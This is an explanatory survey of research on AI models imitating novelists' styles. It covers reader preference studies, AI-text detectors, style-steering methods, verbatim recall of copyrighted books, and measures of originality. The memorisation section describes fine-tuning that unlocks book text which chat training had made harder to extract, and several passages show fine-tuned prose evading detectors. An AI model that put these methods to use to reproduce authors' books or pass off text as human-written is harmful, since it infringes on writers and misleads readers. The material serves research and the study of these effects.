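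The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three of them imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the style written by the doctoral students, and the account of the scene. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions and wrote 50 passages each.

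The researchers then paired each human passage with a machine passage on the same scene, without telling readers which was which. The 28 writers also served as expert readers, but none judged their own work. The general readers were college-educated people recruited online from Britain and the United States. To judge stylistic fidelity, readers saw the author's original passage and picked the imitation closer to it in voice and style. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations and picked the better-written one. Altogether, the readers made 10,920 choices.

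### How a page becomes a training example

For the second half of the study, the researchers kept 30 living authors from the original 50 to gauge the threat to people who still earn money from their books. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. At the time, GPT-4o was the only one of the three models that outsiders could fine-tune through its maker's public interface.

The researchers bought the authors' complete works as e-books and cut the text into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. For each excerpt, GPT-4o described the events in their original order, named the characters and noted whether the narration was in the first or third person. Each training example asked for an excerpt of a certain length about that content, in the style and voice of the named author, and gave the original excerpt as the answer. This method is called instruction back-translation because a model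 writes the instruction from an existing answer.

One page by Annie Ernaux opens, in English translation, "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June". GPT-4o's account of it describes a daughter "recounting a traumatic event" in which her father "attempted to harm the mother". The account keeps most of the facts but loses Ernaux's voice. A model trained on many such pairs practises turning the bland account back into what Ernaux wrote. Since the account already supplies the events, the model mainly has to predict how she words them.

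The researchers usually trained each model on three passes through an author's books, but made only one pass for Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Salman Rushdie and Haruki Murakami, who had more or longer books. They left out the passage each model would later have to imitate.

Each of the 30 models then wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human versions of the same scene. If a passage copied the author word for word or left out part of the scene, they generated another. They also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors and "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency" in the models' passages. The human passages don't seem to have been corrected in the same way, since one still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing" when the judges saw it.

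### What the readers chose

The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers picked the machine's passage over the human one.

| Machine writer | Experts: closer to the author | Experts: better written | General readers: closer to the author | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 17% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32% | 19% | 53% | 62% |
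| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38% | 43% | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

In their main results, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts strongly preferred the human passages to those of the prompted models taken together, with odds ratios of 0.16 on fidelity and 0.13 on quality. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the machine passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 on fidelity and 1.87 on quality.

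Experts chose the machine in roughly 200 of 270 comparisons, about three times as often as they chose the human. The odds ratio is larger, at 8.16, because the study divides the machine's odds, 200/70, by the human's, 70/200. On quality, the odds ratio of 1.87 means the machine won 58% of comparisons, with a margin of error from 52% to 64%.

So the experts changed their minds a great deal about likeness and less about quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already won 43% of the quality comparisons with a prompt alone, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Claude was the best writer among the prompted models, but the study did not fine-tune it.

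When the models worked from a prompt, general readers had no clear preference on fidelity (odds ratio 1.06), but they already thought the models wrote better (1.82). After fine-tuning, these ratios rose to 16.65 for fidelity and 5.42 for quality. In the first version of the paper, which had 131 general readers, general readers and experts didn't differ significantly after fine-tuning, so their tastes seemed to have converged. In the later version, which had 516, general readers favour the fine-tuned model by a clearly wider margin than the experts do. The expert results are the same in both versions.

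The general readers hardly agreed with one another, though. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts, depending on the task. For general readers it was about 0.1, except on the fidelity of fine-tuned passages, where it was 0.26. Their 70% preference on quality is an average over people who often disagreed about the same pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues had also planned for only 120 general readers, and added most of the 516 after the first version was out. The result is not close enough for this to be worrying.

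### A rice bowl on the gas burner

The passages show what the extra training changed. In Han Kang's *The White Book*, the narrator's mother gives birth alone in winter and the baby dies. The prompted GPT-4o wrote of "a candle flickering in a relentless wind" and a stillness that settled over the mother "like a shroud". GPT-4 had used the same simile for isolation in its chapters of *The Trial*. Gemini called the room "a battlefield of sweat and tears".

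In the fine-tuned model's version, the mother "filled the biggest rice bowl with water, then put it on the gas burner". She cuts some thread, lies down when she can no longer stand, and murmurs to the child to go on living. The passage uses few phrases to direct the reader's emotions, and its sentences get shorter towards the end, as Han Kang's do in the English translation. The rice bowl is a mistake, since people don't boil water in one on a burner. But readers found the model's version closer to the original than the human versions in 69 of 72 comparisons.

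GPT-4o had already been through the training that makes chat models write alike, but a fairly small amount of further training on one author's pages largely removed the flatness from its prose. Flat prose was therefore a strong default, and the model could still write in other ways. This agrees with the evidence that base models lose variety during later training, and it suggests that the passages obtained by prompting understate what the model can do.

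The fine-tuned models picked up an author's favourite material too. In the Junot Díaz scene, a man's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. The fine-tuned model's version mentions *fukú*, the curse that runs through Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, though the passage it was imitating doesn't contain the word. Such borrowing could be considered style or memory, but it plainly helped with the judges.

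### One passage per author

On fidelity, the fine-tuned model beat the human writers for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. The median win rates were 83% and 67%. The range is wide:

| Author | Machine closer to the author | Machine better written |
|---|---|---|
| Roxane Gay | 98% | 71% |
| Han Kang | 95% | 88% |
| Kazuo Ishiguro | 94% | 49% |
| Cheryl Strayed | 91% | 92% |
| Yoko Ogawa | 61% | 54% |
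| Annie Ernaux | 51% | 55% |
| Tony Tulathimutte | 18% | 55% |

These rates combine the two groups of readers, and 63 of the 72 judgements for each author came from general readers. They also depend on a single machine passage per author. If a model happened to write a good imitation of Gay and a poor one of Ernaux, the table would show a difference between the authors that might disappear on a second attempt. The main statistical analysis accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for dozens of readers judging the same passage, so the study measures readers' tastes more reliably than it measures each model's ability.

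Readers nearly always thought that the machine sounded more like Ishiguro, but they were evenly split on which passage was better written. For Tulathimutte, who writes satirical fiction full of internet slang, the machine did better on quality than on likeness. In the university's announcement, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (UMSI, 2026), Dhillon attributes the model's failure with him partly to his small output of two books, and partly to his transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone.

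The explanation based on output is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the amount of training text made no detectable difference. The training sets ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. Each extra million tokens went with a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the fidelity win rate and 0.3 in the quality win rate, and both could easily be zero. But with 30 authors and one passage each, the estimate is imprecise. For a difference of nine million tokens, the margin of error on fidelity runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 34. The token count probably includes repeated passes through the same books, since two novels contain far fewer than 0.89 million tokens. Two books can be enough for a good imitation, but the data don't show whether twenty would be better.

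Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting for each author. Fine-tuning produced a median gain of 34 points on fidelity and 13 on quality. For six of the 30 authors, quality stayed the same or fell.

### Detectors and clichés

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one in 30) and none of the human ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. These results would be expected if detectors mainly recognise a model's default prose, which fine-tuning replaces.

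To find out what the detectors were responding to, the researchers measured cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed candidate clichés, two of the researchers separately removed the phrases they didn't consider clichés, and the measure included only phrases that both had kept. Across all 330 passages, cliché density correlated at 0.60 with Pangram's score.

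They then asked how much clichés explain the experts' dislike of passages that Pangram flags. In the prompted half of the study, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which could be zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes the quirks of machine prose rather than just hiding them.

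The conclusion is plausible, but this analysis supports it less than it seems to. Pangram's scores are nearly always close to 0 for people and close to 1 for prompted models, so in that half of the study the score is almost a label for who wrote the passage. The odds ratios for a flagged passage, 0.16 on fidelity and 0.13 on quality, are the same as those for machine authorship. After fine-tuning, nearly every passage scores close to 0, which leaves hardly any variation to explain. Even before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only about a sixth of the link, and adding the other features the researchers measured raised that to a quarter. Most of what the experts disliked in the prompted passages was something else, perhaps the over-explained emotions that Dhillon mentions.

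### Eighty-one dollars

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the median cost of using a model was 99.7% lower.

As the researchers acknowledge, the $25,000 pays for a finished manuscript, while the $81 pays for raw text that somebody has to select, join and edit. At 450 words a passage, a 100,000-word novel would need about 220 passages, each requiring a detailed account of what happens in it. In the study those accounts came from published books, but a real user would have to invent the novel first. The saving is still large for someone who already has a plot and wants it written in a famous writer's style, which is the use that worries the books' authors.

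### A page is not a novel

A 450-word passage can show voice, but it is little evidence that a model can sustain it. Dhillon told UMSI that he was fairly confident the likeness would hold over longer texts. He was less sure about plot, character and consistency across tens of thousands of words, and expects that a writer would have to steer the model scene by scene. In earlier tests, GPT-4's long imitation of Hašek began to drift by its second thousand words, which gives some reason to doubt that voice would hold either. A fine-tuned model may drift less, because the style is in its weights and doesn't depend on the text in its context.

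The accounts also gave every imitator the characters, the order of events and the narrator. Many of the habits that make generated fiction flat involve plot, such as neat endings, single storylines and protagonists who come to accept things. Because the plots here came from Han Kang and Ishiguro, the study can't show whether fine-tuning would remove those habits. The comparison was fair, since machines and people worked under the same conditions, but it tested wording rather than invention.

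The students came from programmes that have produced many prize-winning writers, and several have since won fellowships or book contracts. But good writers don't spend years learning to sound like somebody else, and $75 pays for perhaps an afternoon's work. Radu Albala, who wrote the ending to Caragiale's unfinished novel, had known his author's work for years. The fine-tuned model was closer to Albala's position than the students were. It had been trained on this same exercise, writing a page from an account of its content, using everything its author had published, while the students had 20 excerpts. The result shows that a machine trained on one author can beat a talented generalist at pastiche. Readers saw the author's own passage as a reference, not as a competing entry, so the 74% doesn't measure how many would take the machine's page for the real one.

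Translation complicates the results for a few authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues list Ernaux, Han Kang, Ogawa and Murakami as writing in other languages, and say they used a single translator for each to keep the voice consistent. But their 22 Murakami titles include *A Wild Sheep Chase* (translated by Alfred Birnbaum), *The Wind-Up Bird Chronicle* (Jay Rubin) and *Kafka on the Shore* (Philip Gabriel). Pamuk, who writes in Turkish and had the largest training set, isn't on their list of translated authors. A model fine-tuned on several translators probably learns a blend of their styles. That blend may be as good a version of Murakami as any for readers who know him only in English, but it is weaker evidence that a model can imitate one person's style.

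All the models in the study date from 2024. A newer model might do better with the same 20 excerpts, or it might copy them, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Amazon reviews.

### One tag in front of every sentence

Other researchers have tried to put an author's style into a model with fewer resources, or to separate style more cleanly from subject matter. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-Neo, a small open model with 1.3 billion weights, on 115,471 sentences by Charles Dickens, Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Louisa May Alcott and Herman Melville. Each sentence began with a short tag, a number identifying its author, and the model learned to continue from the tag. After training, the tag alone was enough to produce a sentence for that author.

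The researchers trained the model in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Here the adapter had 3.1 million weights, about 0.2% of the total. LoRA took 12 gigabytes of storage, compared with 44 for full fine-tuning, and cut about half an hour from a five-hour training run. The model trained with LoRA sometimes kept repeating words after a sentence had ended, and they trimmed the repetitions.

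Rezaei and colleagues trained a classifier on the real sentences, which named the right novelist 87% of the time, and used it to judge 50,000 generated ones. They conclude that the generated sentences carry the authors' distinctive patterns, but some of their examples point to subject matter instead. They recognise Austen by a party and by a woman shopping, Twain by boys and the Mississippi, and Melville by men and boys. Dickens's "had got" is closer to style than the other traits they mention, though it is simply British English. The model's input contains only a tag and nothing about the content of the sentence, so the model has to learn an author's topics and phrasing together. A classifier trained on the same novels would score it higher for both.

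### Subtracting the subject

In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) try to make an adapter learn only an author's phrasing. They have a language model rewrite each author's passages as plain statements that keep the events and drop the style, then train a first adapter on those statements. Each layer of a language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers called an activation, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first adapter responds most strongly to certain directions in that space, and because it was trained only on content, those directions should mostly carry content.

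The researchers put the strongest of these directions into a matrix $V$, throw the first adapter away, and subtract from every activation $x$ the part that lies along them:

$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the content direction ran along the first, removing that direction would leave (0, 4). A second adapter is then trained on the author's real passages, using the reduced activations. It can't use the removed directions, so its predictions have to depend more on the remaining ones.

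The test of the method used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Each request named an author and a subject. The style score depends on how often six classifiers attribute the generated text to the right author. The last column counts the word sequences that the generated text shares with the author's training text, so a lower figure means less copying.

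| Method | Style score | Requested content kept | Overlap with the author's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the author | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning with content removed | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Removing the content directions improved the likeness and reduced the copying. When Wang and colleagues removed 16 directions per module instead of four, the copying fell further and the likeness hardly changed. When they first warmed up the adapter on the author's original text, the likeness stayed about the same, but overlap rose from 27 to 46 and the score for following the requested content dropped from 68 to 39. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore probably seems to imitate an author well partly because the model reuses the author's material.

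No people judged the passages, and four of the six classifiers were built with the same method that the test was evaluating, though the other two ranked the methods in the same order. On genuine passages by these 30 authors, the six classifiers average only about 62% correct, so if the two scales are comparable, a score of 55 is closer to the score for real text than it looks. A passage can also score well without making sense. Asked for a story about stranded people in the manner of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, the method produced one that all six classifiers attributed to him, but its narrator has "no home to go to" and is, in the same sentence, "a tramp who had a home".

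### Five dials

In *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid training for each new author by describing any writer with five numbers, for classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. The name comes from the Big Five personality traits in psychology.

To find the direction for one of these qualities inside a model, the researchers chose classic books strong in it, such as *Robinson Crusoe* for narrativity, and had GPT-4 rewrite passages neutrally. The direction is the average difference between the model's activations for the original and for the neutral version. All five directions share a large component, a general shift from plain to literary prose, which the researchers split off and treated separately.

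A new author needs only a few sample passages. Projecting them onto the five directions gives the author's coordinates. While the model writes, the program compares its current position with those coordinates at every token and nudges the activation $h$ towards them:

$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda\,\rho_k\,(s_k^{\text{author}} - s_k^{\text{now}})\,v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction for quality $k$, the two $s_k$ terms are the author's score and the model's current score on that quality, $\rho_k$ is the natural size of the direction, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the push. A similar term shifts the text toward literary prose in general. Each push weakens as the text gets closer to the target.

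In the test, Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023, rewrote neutral passages in the styles of Edmund Burke, George Orwell, Robert Louis Stevenson and Jane Austen. Two people rated the results for likeness and for preserving the meaning. Averaged over the four books, the five dials scored 72 out of 100, against 48 for putting samples in the prompt and 54 for a LoRA adapter. The best other method that changes the model's activations scored 68, so the gain seems to come mostly from changing activations and less from having five named qualities.

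Zhang and colleagues also change one style setting at a time to show its effect. With ornateness low, a sentence about a kind lady says that she is "friendly and gracious". With ornateness high, she is "all affability and condescension". The second phrase is Austen's own, from Mr Collins's praise of Lady Catherine in *Pride and Prejudice*, a book that very probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The higher setting may have made plain English ornate, or it may have helped the model to retrieve the original line. One of the study's automatic scores counts the words a rewrite shares with the original, so it rewards both equally.

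The method works only on models whose internals are open, and its five qualities come from English classics. Kafka would probably score low on ornateness and fairly high on narrative, but the method would produce the same prose for any two writers with the same five scores. None of the qualities covers the small hedging words that set Kafka apart from his contemporaries.

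## Whether the imitation is new writing or remembered text

A model that writes "all affability and condescension" when it imitates Jane Austen may have composed the phrase in her style, or it may be repeating *Pride and Prejudice*. *FictionalQA* (2025), a paper about what models memorise, distinguishes three kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, a model can reproduce a training text exactly. In factual memorisation, it keeps the content but changes the words. In stylistic memorisation, the content is different but the form is similar, down to overused words and phrases. Models very often pick up a style without memorising the source texts word for word, so an imitation can depend on training and still be new writing. But a fine-tuned model can mix new writing and remembered text in the same paragraph.

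### What fine-tuning brings out

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of 81 copyrighted books, by 47 contemporary authors, language models could reproduce verbatim. Two of the researchers, Chakrabarty and Ginsburg, also worked on the study in which readers preferred fine-tuned imitations to human ones. The training task was nearly the same as in that study, with models learning to reconstruct a page from a description of it. This time the researchers held whole books out of training and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on them.

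Their score is the percentage of a book's words that a model can reproduce. A word counts if it is part of a run of at least five words that appears in any of the model's many attempts. Runs that were already in the account of the page don't count. The researchers also ran two controls to see how high the score goes when there is nothing to recall.

| Comparison | Average share of the book |
|---|---|
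| Two unrelated books | 0.9% |
| A book and the fine-tuned models' output for an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.4% |
| Three models fine-tuned on the same author's other books | 35.2% |
| Three models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami, tested on 32 other authors | 48.5% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o did no better than chance, and none of its runs of matching text exceeded 26 words. Afterwards, it reproduced 92% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 86% of Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*, and Gemini reproduced 85% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. The longest matching run was over 460 words.

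The averages make the copying look more extensive than it is. In the Murakami experiment, about 77% of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, many of which are common phrases. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more. The score also combines matches from many attempts, so a single attempt reproduces much less of the book. But chance can't explain the result for *Coraline*, where 69% of the book was reproduced in runs of at least 50 words.

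GPT-4o, fine-tuned on Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's other books, mixed invented and remembered text when it wrote a scene from her novel *Americanah*. At a dinner party in Manhattan, a Haitian woman says that race was never an issue in her relationship with a white man, and the heroine, Ifemelu, contradicts her. The model made up most of the party, including a host and the Haitian woman's "honeysuckle-and-wine voice". But it reproduced about 200 words of Ifemelu's reply word for word, then invented a different ending to the speech. A reader who didn't know the novel couldn't tell which parts were copied.

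### Where the text was stored

Murakami's novels don't contain Gaiman's sentences, so the model must have learned them in pretraining, before it was fine-tuned on Murakami. Its weights make each next word of a book so probable, given the words before it, that the model can write the book out again, even though the book isn't stored as a file that someone could open.

Liu and colleagues could compare the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B because its developer released both. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book, with unbroken passages of up to 2,680 words. The chat model reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, but after fine-tuning on Murakami it reproduced between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chat training had therefore made the books harder to extract without removing them from the model. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning texts were all in English.

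Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had to be fine-tuned on Murakami to reproduce memorized text. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well when the models were tested on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories barely raised the score and produced almost no long runs of copied text, so learning to turn a summary into a story is not enough. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data, so that fine-tuning trains the model to retrieve text it has already memorized.

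This explanation is plausible, but the machine-written stories, which come from the SimpleStories collection, differ from Woolf in other ways. Perhaps training on any ambitious prose would have led the model to reproduce Atwood's text. Fine-tuning on good novels written after the model's pretraining would test this.

Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest runs from each book. About 90% of the runs over 150 words were missing, but only 13% were missing when the search ignored differences in capitals and punctuation. Scattered web copies in the pretraining data could therefore account for much of the recall, though 80 of the 81 books also appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. The models reproduced more of the books that had more Goodreads ratings (a correlation of 0.70), so they are much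 less likely to reproduce a little-known writer's work word for word. This probably also explains why the Murakami experiment, whose test books included many bestsellers, scored higher than the experiment on authors' own books.

### What a low overlap score rules out

The passages that readers preferred look quite different from the author's own text. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced the few outputs that copied the author's page, then compared the rest with that page using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23.

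ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $L$ words, and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual version is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"The clerk put his hat on the desk" and "The old clerk left his hat on a chair" share the five-word series "the clerk his hat on". The sentences have eight and nine words, so the score is (2 × 5)/(8 + 9), or about 0.59. Identical texts score 1.

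A score around 0.2 is low. GPT-4o wrote plain summaries for Liu and colleagues that were about half the length of the original pages, and these averaged 0.19 against those pages. The fine-tuned passages therefore share roughly as much wording with the original as a summary would.

But the score can't rule out a copied sentence. If the imitation and the original each have 400 words, a score of 0.2 means that they share 80 words in the same order. These could be 80 scattered instances of "the", "of" and "she", or one copied sentence of 30 words and 50 scattered words.

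The case for learned style is that the researchers kept the target pages out of the fine-tuning data and found little verbatim text in the outputs, either from those pages or from the rest of the author's complete works. Some of the remaining overlap comes from the detailed account of the scene that the models had to follow. Someone who reads a novelist's collected works and then writes a page in the same manner, without copying a sentence, has learned the style in any ordinary sense.

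A model may have seen a page in pretraining even if the page was excluded from fine-tuning, so its imitation could be partly recall. Liu and colleagues used books by the same author for both training and testing with 15 authors, and 14 of these were among the 30 for whom the preference study fine-tuned a model. Their test books include Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad* and Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, and the preference study took scenes from both. The preference study excluded only the page itself from fine-tuning, so the model could train on the rest of the same novel. The researchers also threw out copies before scoring, so the published scores don't show how often the models copied.

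Learned style probably accounts for most of the wording. Copying on the scale of *Coraline* would have been obvious in a 450-word passage, and the researchers were looking for it. Even one copied phrase could still have tipped the choice on likeness, though, because readers saw the author's original page only when they judged likeness. It would have mattered much less for quality, which may partly explain why the experts favoured the machine by a wider margin on likeness than on quality.

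### People borrow too

The human imitations in the same study also overlap with the originals. In the scene from *The Underground Railroad*, a speaker says that Valentine Farm, a refuge for Black people, is a delusion and that America is an even greater one. Whitehead calls America "the grandest one of all". The fine-tuned model wrote "the grandest delusion of them all", and so did one of the students. Another student opened with "Valentine Farm is a delusion", as did the model and Whitehead. The account that the students and the model worked from probably contained these words. Someone who found them only in the model's version could easily have thought the model was recalling the novel.

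A fair test of borrowing therefore needs a human baseline, which Gupta and Ishihara provide in their study of Amazon reviews. They score the similarity of two sentences by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the number of different sequences across the two. "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" and Gemini 3 Pro's version, which replaces "fitbit" with "the developers", share five sequences out of ten, for a score of 0.5. They take the score of the closest pair of sentences for each author and average the results. The average was 0.33 between two groups of reviews by the same person, and over 0.9 between the samples and Gemini's reviews. The other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.29, below the human baseline, but this is partly because a single generated review has fewer sentences to match than a group of three.

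In their legal discussion, Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI systems copy texts rather than read them as people do, because human memory doesn't store texts word for word. This is a good argument about how companies build the models, but it doesn't show whether a particular page is new. People also know poems by heart, and a model can write a sentence that nobody has written before.

A person who quotes 200 words from Adichie will nearly always know it, while someone using a fine-tuned model may not. Asking for a different scene does not prevent this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, about 40% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the page described in the request. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different requests. Liu and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a model for an author's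 style may publish the author's sentences without realising.

### Tracing a text to its sources

Other researchers have tried to measure originality by searching for a text's phrases in everything else people have written. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, call their measure the Creativity Index. For a chosen length $L$, they mark every word that belongs to a sequence of $L$ or more words found somewhere in a collection of 900 million web documents. The share of words left unmarked is the text's uniqueness at that length. The index adds up the uniqueness over a range of lengths:

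$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(x, n)$$

Suppose a sentence has ten words, and the web contains the first five in that order but no longer part of it. Its uniqueness is 0.5 at length five and 1 at every greater length, so its index over lengths five to seven would be 2.5 out of 3. For famous books, the researchers first removed any web document that copied or quoted the passage, because otherwise Hemingway's own writing would score zero.

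Professional writers scored higher than five models from 2020 to 2024, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Counting close paraphrases as matches widened the gap for novels to 103%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no reliable difference. Chat models scored 30% lower than the base models they came from, but only 9% lower when close paraphrases counted as matches. This fits the other evidence that training after pretraining pushes a model towards stock wording.

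Machine text also drew on fewer sources, with about 13 web documents enough to account for half the words in a passage, compared with 41 for human text. Lu and colleagues compare a model to a DJ, who mixes existing tracks, and a skilled author to a composer. They concede that a match doesn't prove a model memorised a particular document, since the same phrase can appear in thousands.

The comparison with a DJ is only partly right. People also write mostly in sequences that others have used, though the index shows that skilled writers do so less. The writers in the study were published authors and famous speakers, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out mediocre human prose. Classic novels scored highest of the human texts, 22% above popular fiction for young adults. The novels' age may explain some of that gap, because a web collection contains far more recent English than English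 from Dickens's time. A story can also be new in every sentence but follow a plot that the model has generated many times.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also finds fewer unique word sequences in machine-written fiction, but concludes that such sequences mostly indicate unusual wording rather than original ideas. In its tests on problem-solving and research proposals, texts with original ideas didn't necessarily have unusual wording.

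In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the same doubt with 26 professional writers. The writers read fiction from *The New Yorker* and passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, and judged individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and struck the writer as original. Phrases that were rarer in the models' training data were more likely to be creative, but the writers still judged phrases in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. Most phrases in anyone's prose are unremarkable, though, and the writers marked only 7% of all phrases as original.

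One writer picked out "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" from a human story, though its wording is among the most ordinary in the study. GPT-5 wrote that someone says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that is extremely rare and didn't fit its context. Rarer phrases from the two OLMo models fitted their context worse, but rarer phrases from the human writers didn't. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a phrase was creative were about half those for the human stories. So a search can find copied text, but finding no matches doesn't show that the writing is good.

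### How to tell a style from a memory

The cleanest test would use an author whose work wasn't in the pretraining data, such as a novelist whose books all came out later. A researcher would fine-tune the model on only some of the books, then ask it to write scenes from the others. If the imitations were as close as those of Murakami or Ishiguro, recall from pretraining couldn't explain it. The researcher would still have to search the imitations for text copied from the fine-tuning books, and compare the amount with how much the author repeats from one book to the next.

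One can test whether an imitation of a famous author depends on remembered text by removing the borrowed phrases and measuring the likeness again. Wang, Lau and colleagues did something similar by removing the directions for subject matter, and their result suggests that an imitation can remain similar to the author's writing even when it copies much less.

Another approach is to make a model forget. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models on old Dutch literary works in translation, then applied a training method meant to suppress what the models had learned. Similarity to the books fell substantially, but traces of their style remained. The evidence is limited because another language model judged the similarity. It also found some similarity before the models were trained on the books, so part of the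 score probably reflects features that many literary texts share.

Scharrenberg and Sun designed their measure around European copyright law, which can treat close imitation of an author's expression as infringement even when no sentence matches. The law also makes an exception for pastiche, so their framework checks for it separately. The legal verdict on a page may therefore differ from the verdict on whether it is new.

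The cleanest test needs an author whose work the model hasn't trained on, which rules out Kafka, because his books have circulated for so long that every large model has very probably trained on them, in German and in translation. The best substitute is to count the phrases that German imitations on new subjects share with his novels, stories and letters, and to compare that count with the number of phrases *The Castle* shares with *The Trial*.

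## How readers judge machine-written fiction

Researchers have run many experiments on how readers judge machine-written fiction. They test one or more of three things: whether readers can tell that a machine wrote a text, whether they prefer it to a person's writing, and whether they think it resembles the work of the author it imitates. The answers can differ for the same text. For example, a reader may recognise a chatbot's story within a paragraph and still enjoy it.

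### Six stories and 1,682 readers

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tried to separate the effect of a story from the effect of its label. Each of 1,682 adults read and rated one of six short stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, people wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was ChatGPT, regardless of who had written the story.

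Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Their ratings rose by a further 3%, a smaller effect, when readers believed a person had written them. Machine stories falsely labelled as human therefore got the highest ratings, the result that The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) leads with. An earlier version of the study, with 1,498 readers, found the same pattern.

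With 1,682 readers, chance differences between the groups of readers mostly cancel out, but chance differences between the stories don't, because there were only three on each side. To take invented marks out of 100, readers might give the three human stories 60, 60 and 45, and ChatGPT's 58, 58 and 59. ChatGPT's average would then be about 6% higher, even though two of the three human stories scored higher than all of ChatGPT's. Another thousand readers would make the 6% figure more precise, but no more informative about human and machine stories in general.

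Sears and Weisberg then had 905 other people read both kinds of story and guess where each came from. They were right 39% of the time in one study and 52% in the other, while random guessing would give about 50%. Even if only 200 people took part in the 39% study, luck alone would rarely produce a figure below 43%. The low score suggests that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

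People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not. Weisberg takes this as a reason to teach people more about AI. The result would also make sense if people learn to spot machine-written stories by reading many of them, because reading novels doesn't teach anyone that ChatGPT uses the word "unspoken" especially often.

### Two hundred stories from a laboratory

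An experiment in Germany, *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It had 100 students each write an entertaining story of up to 400 words about a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. They had 50 minutes and worked on computers with no internet connection, while a researcher checked that they weren't using their phones. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got the same 100 requests in September 2023. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories without knowing where it came from.

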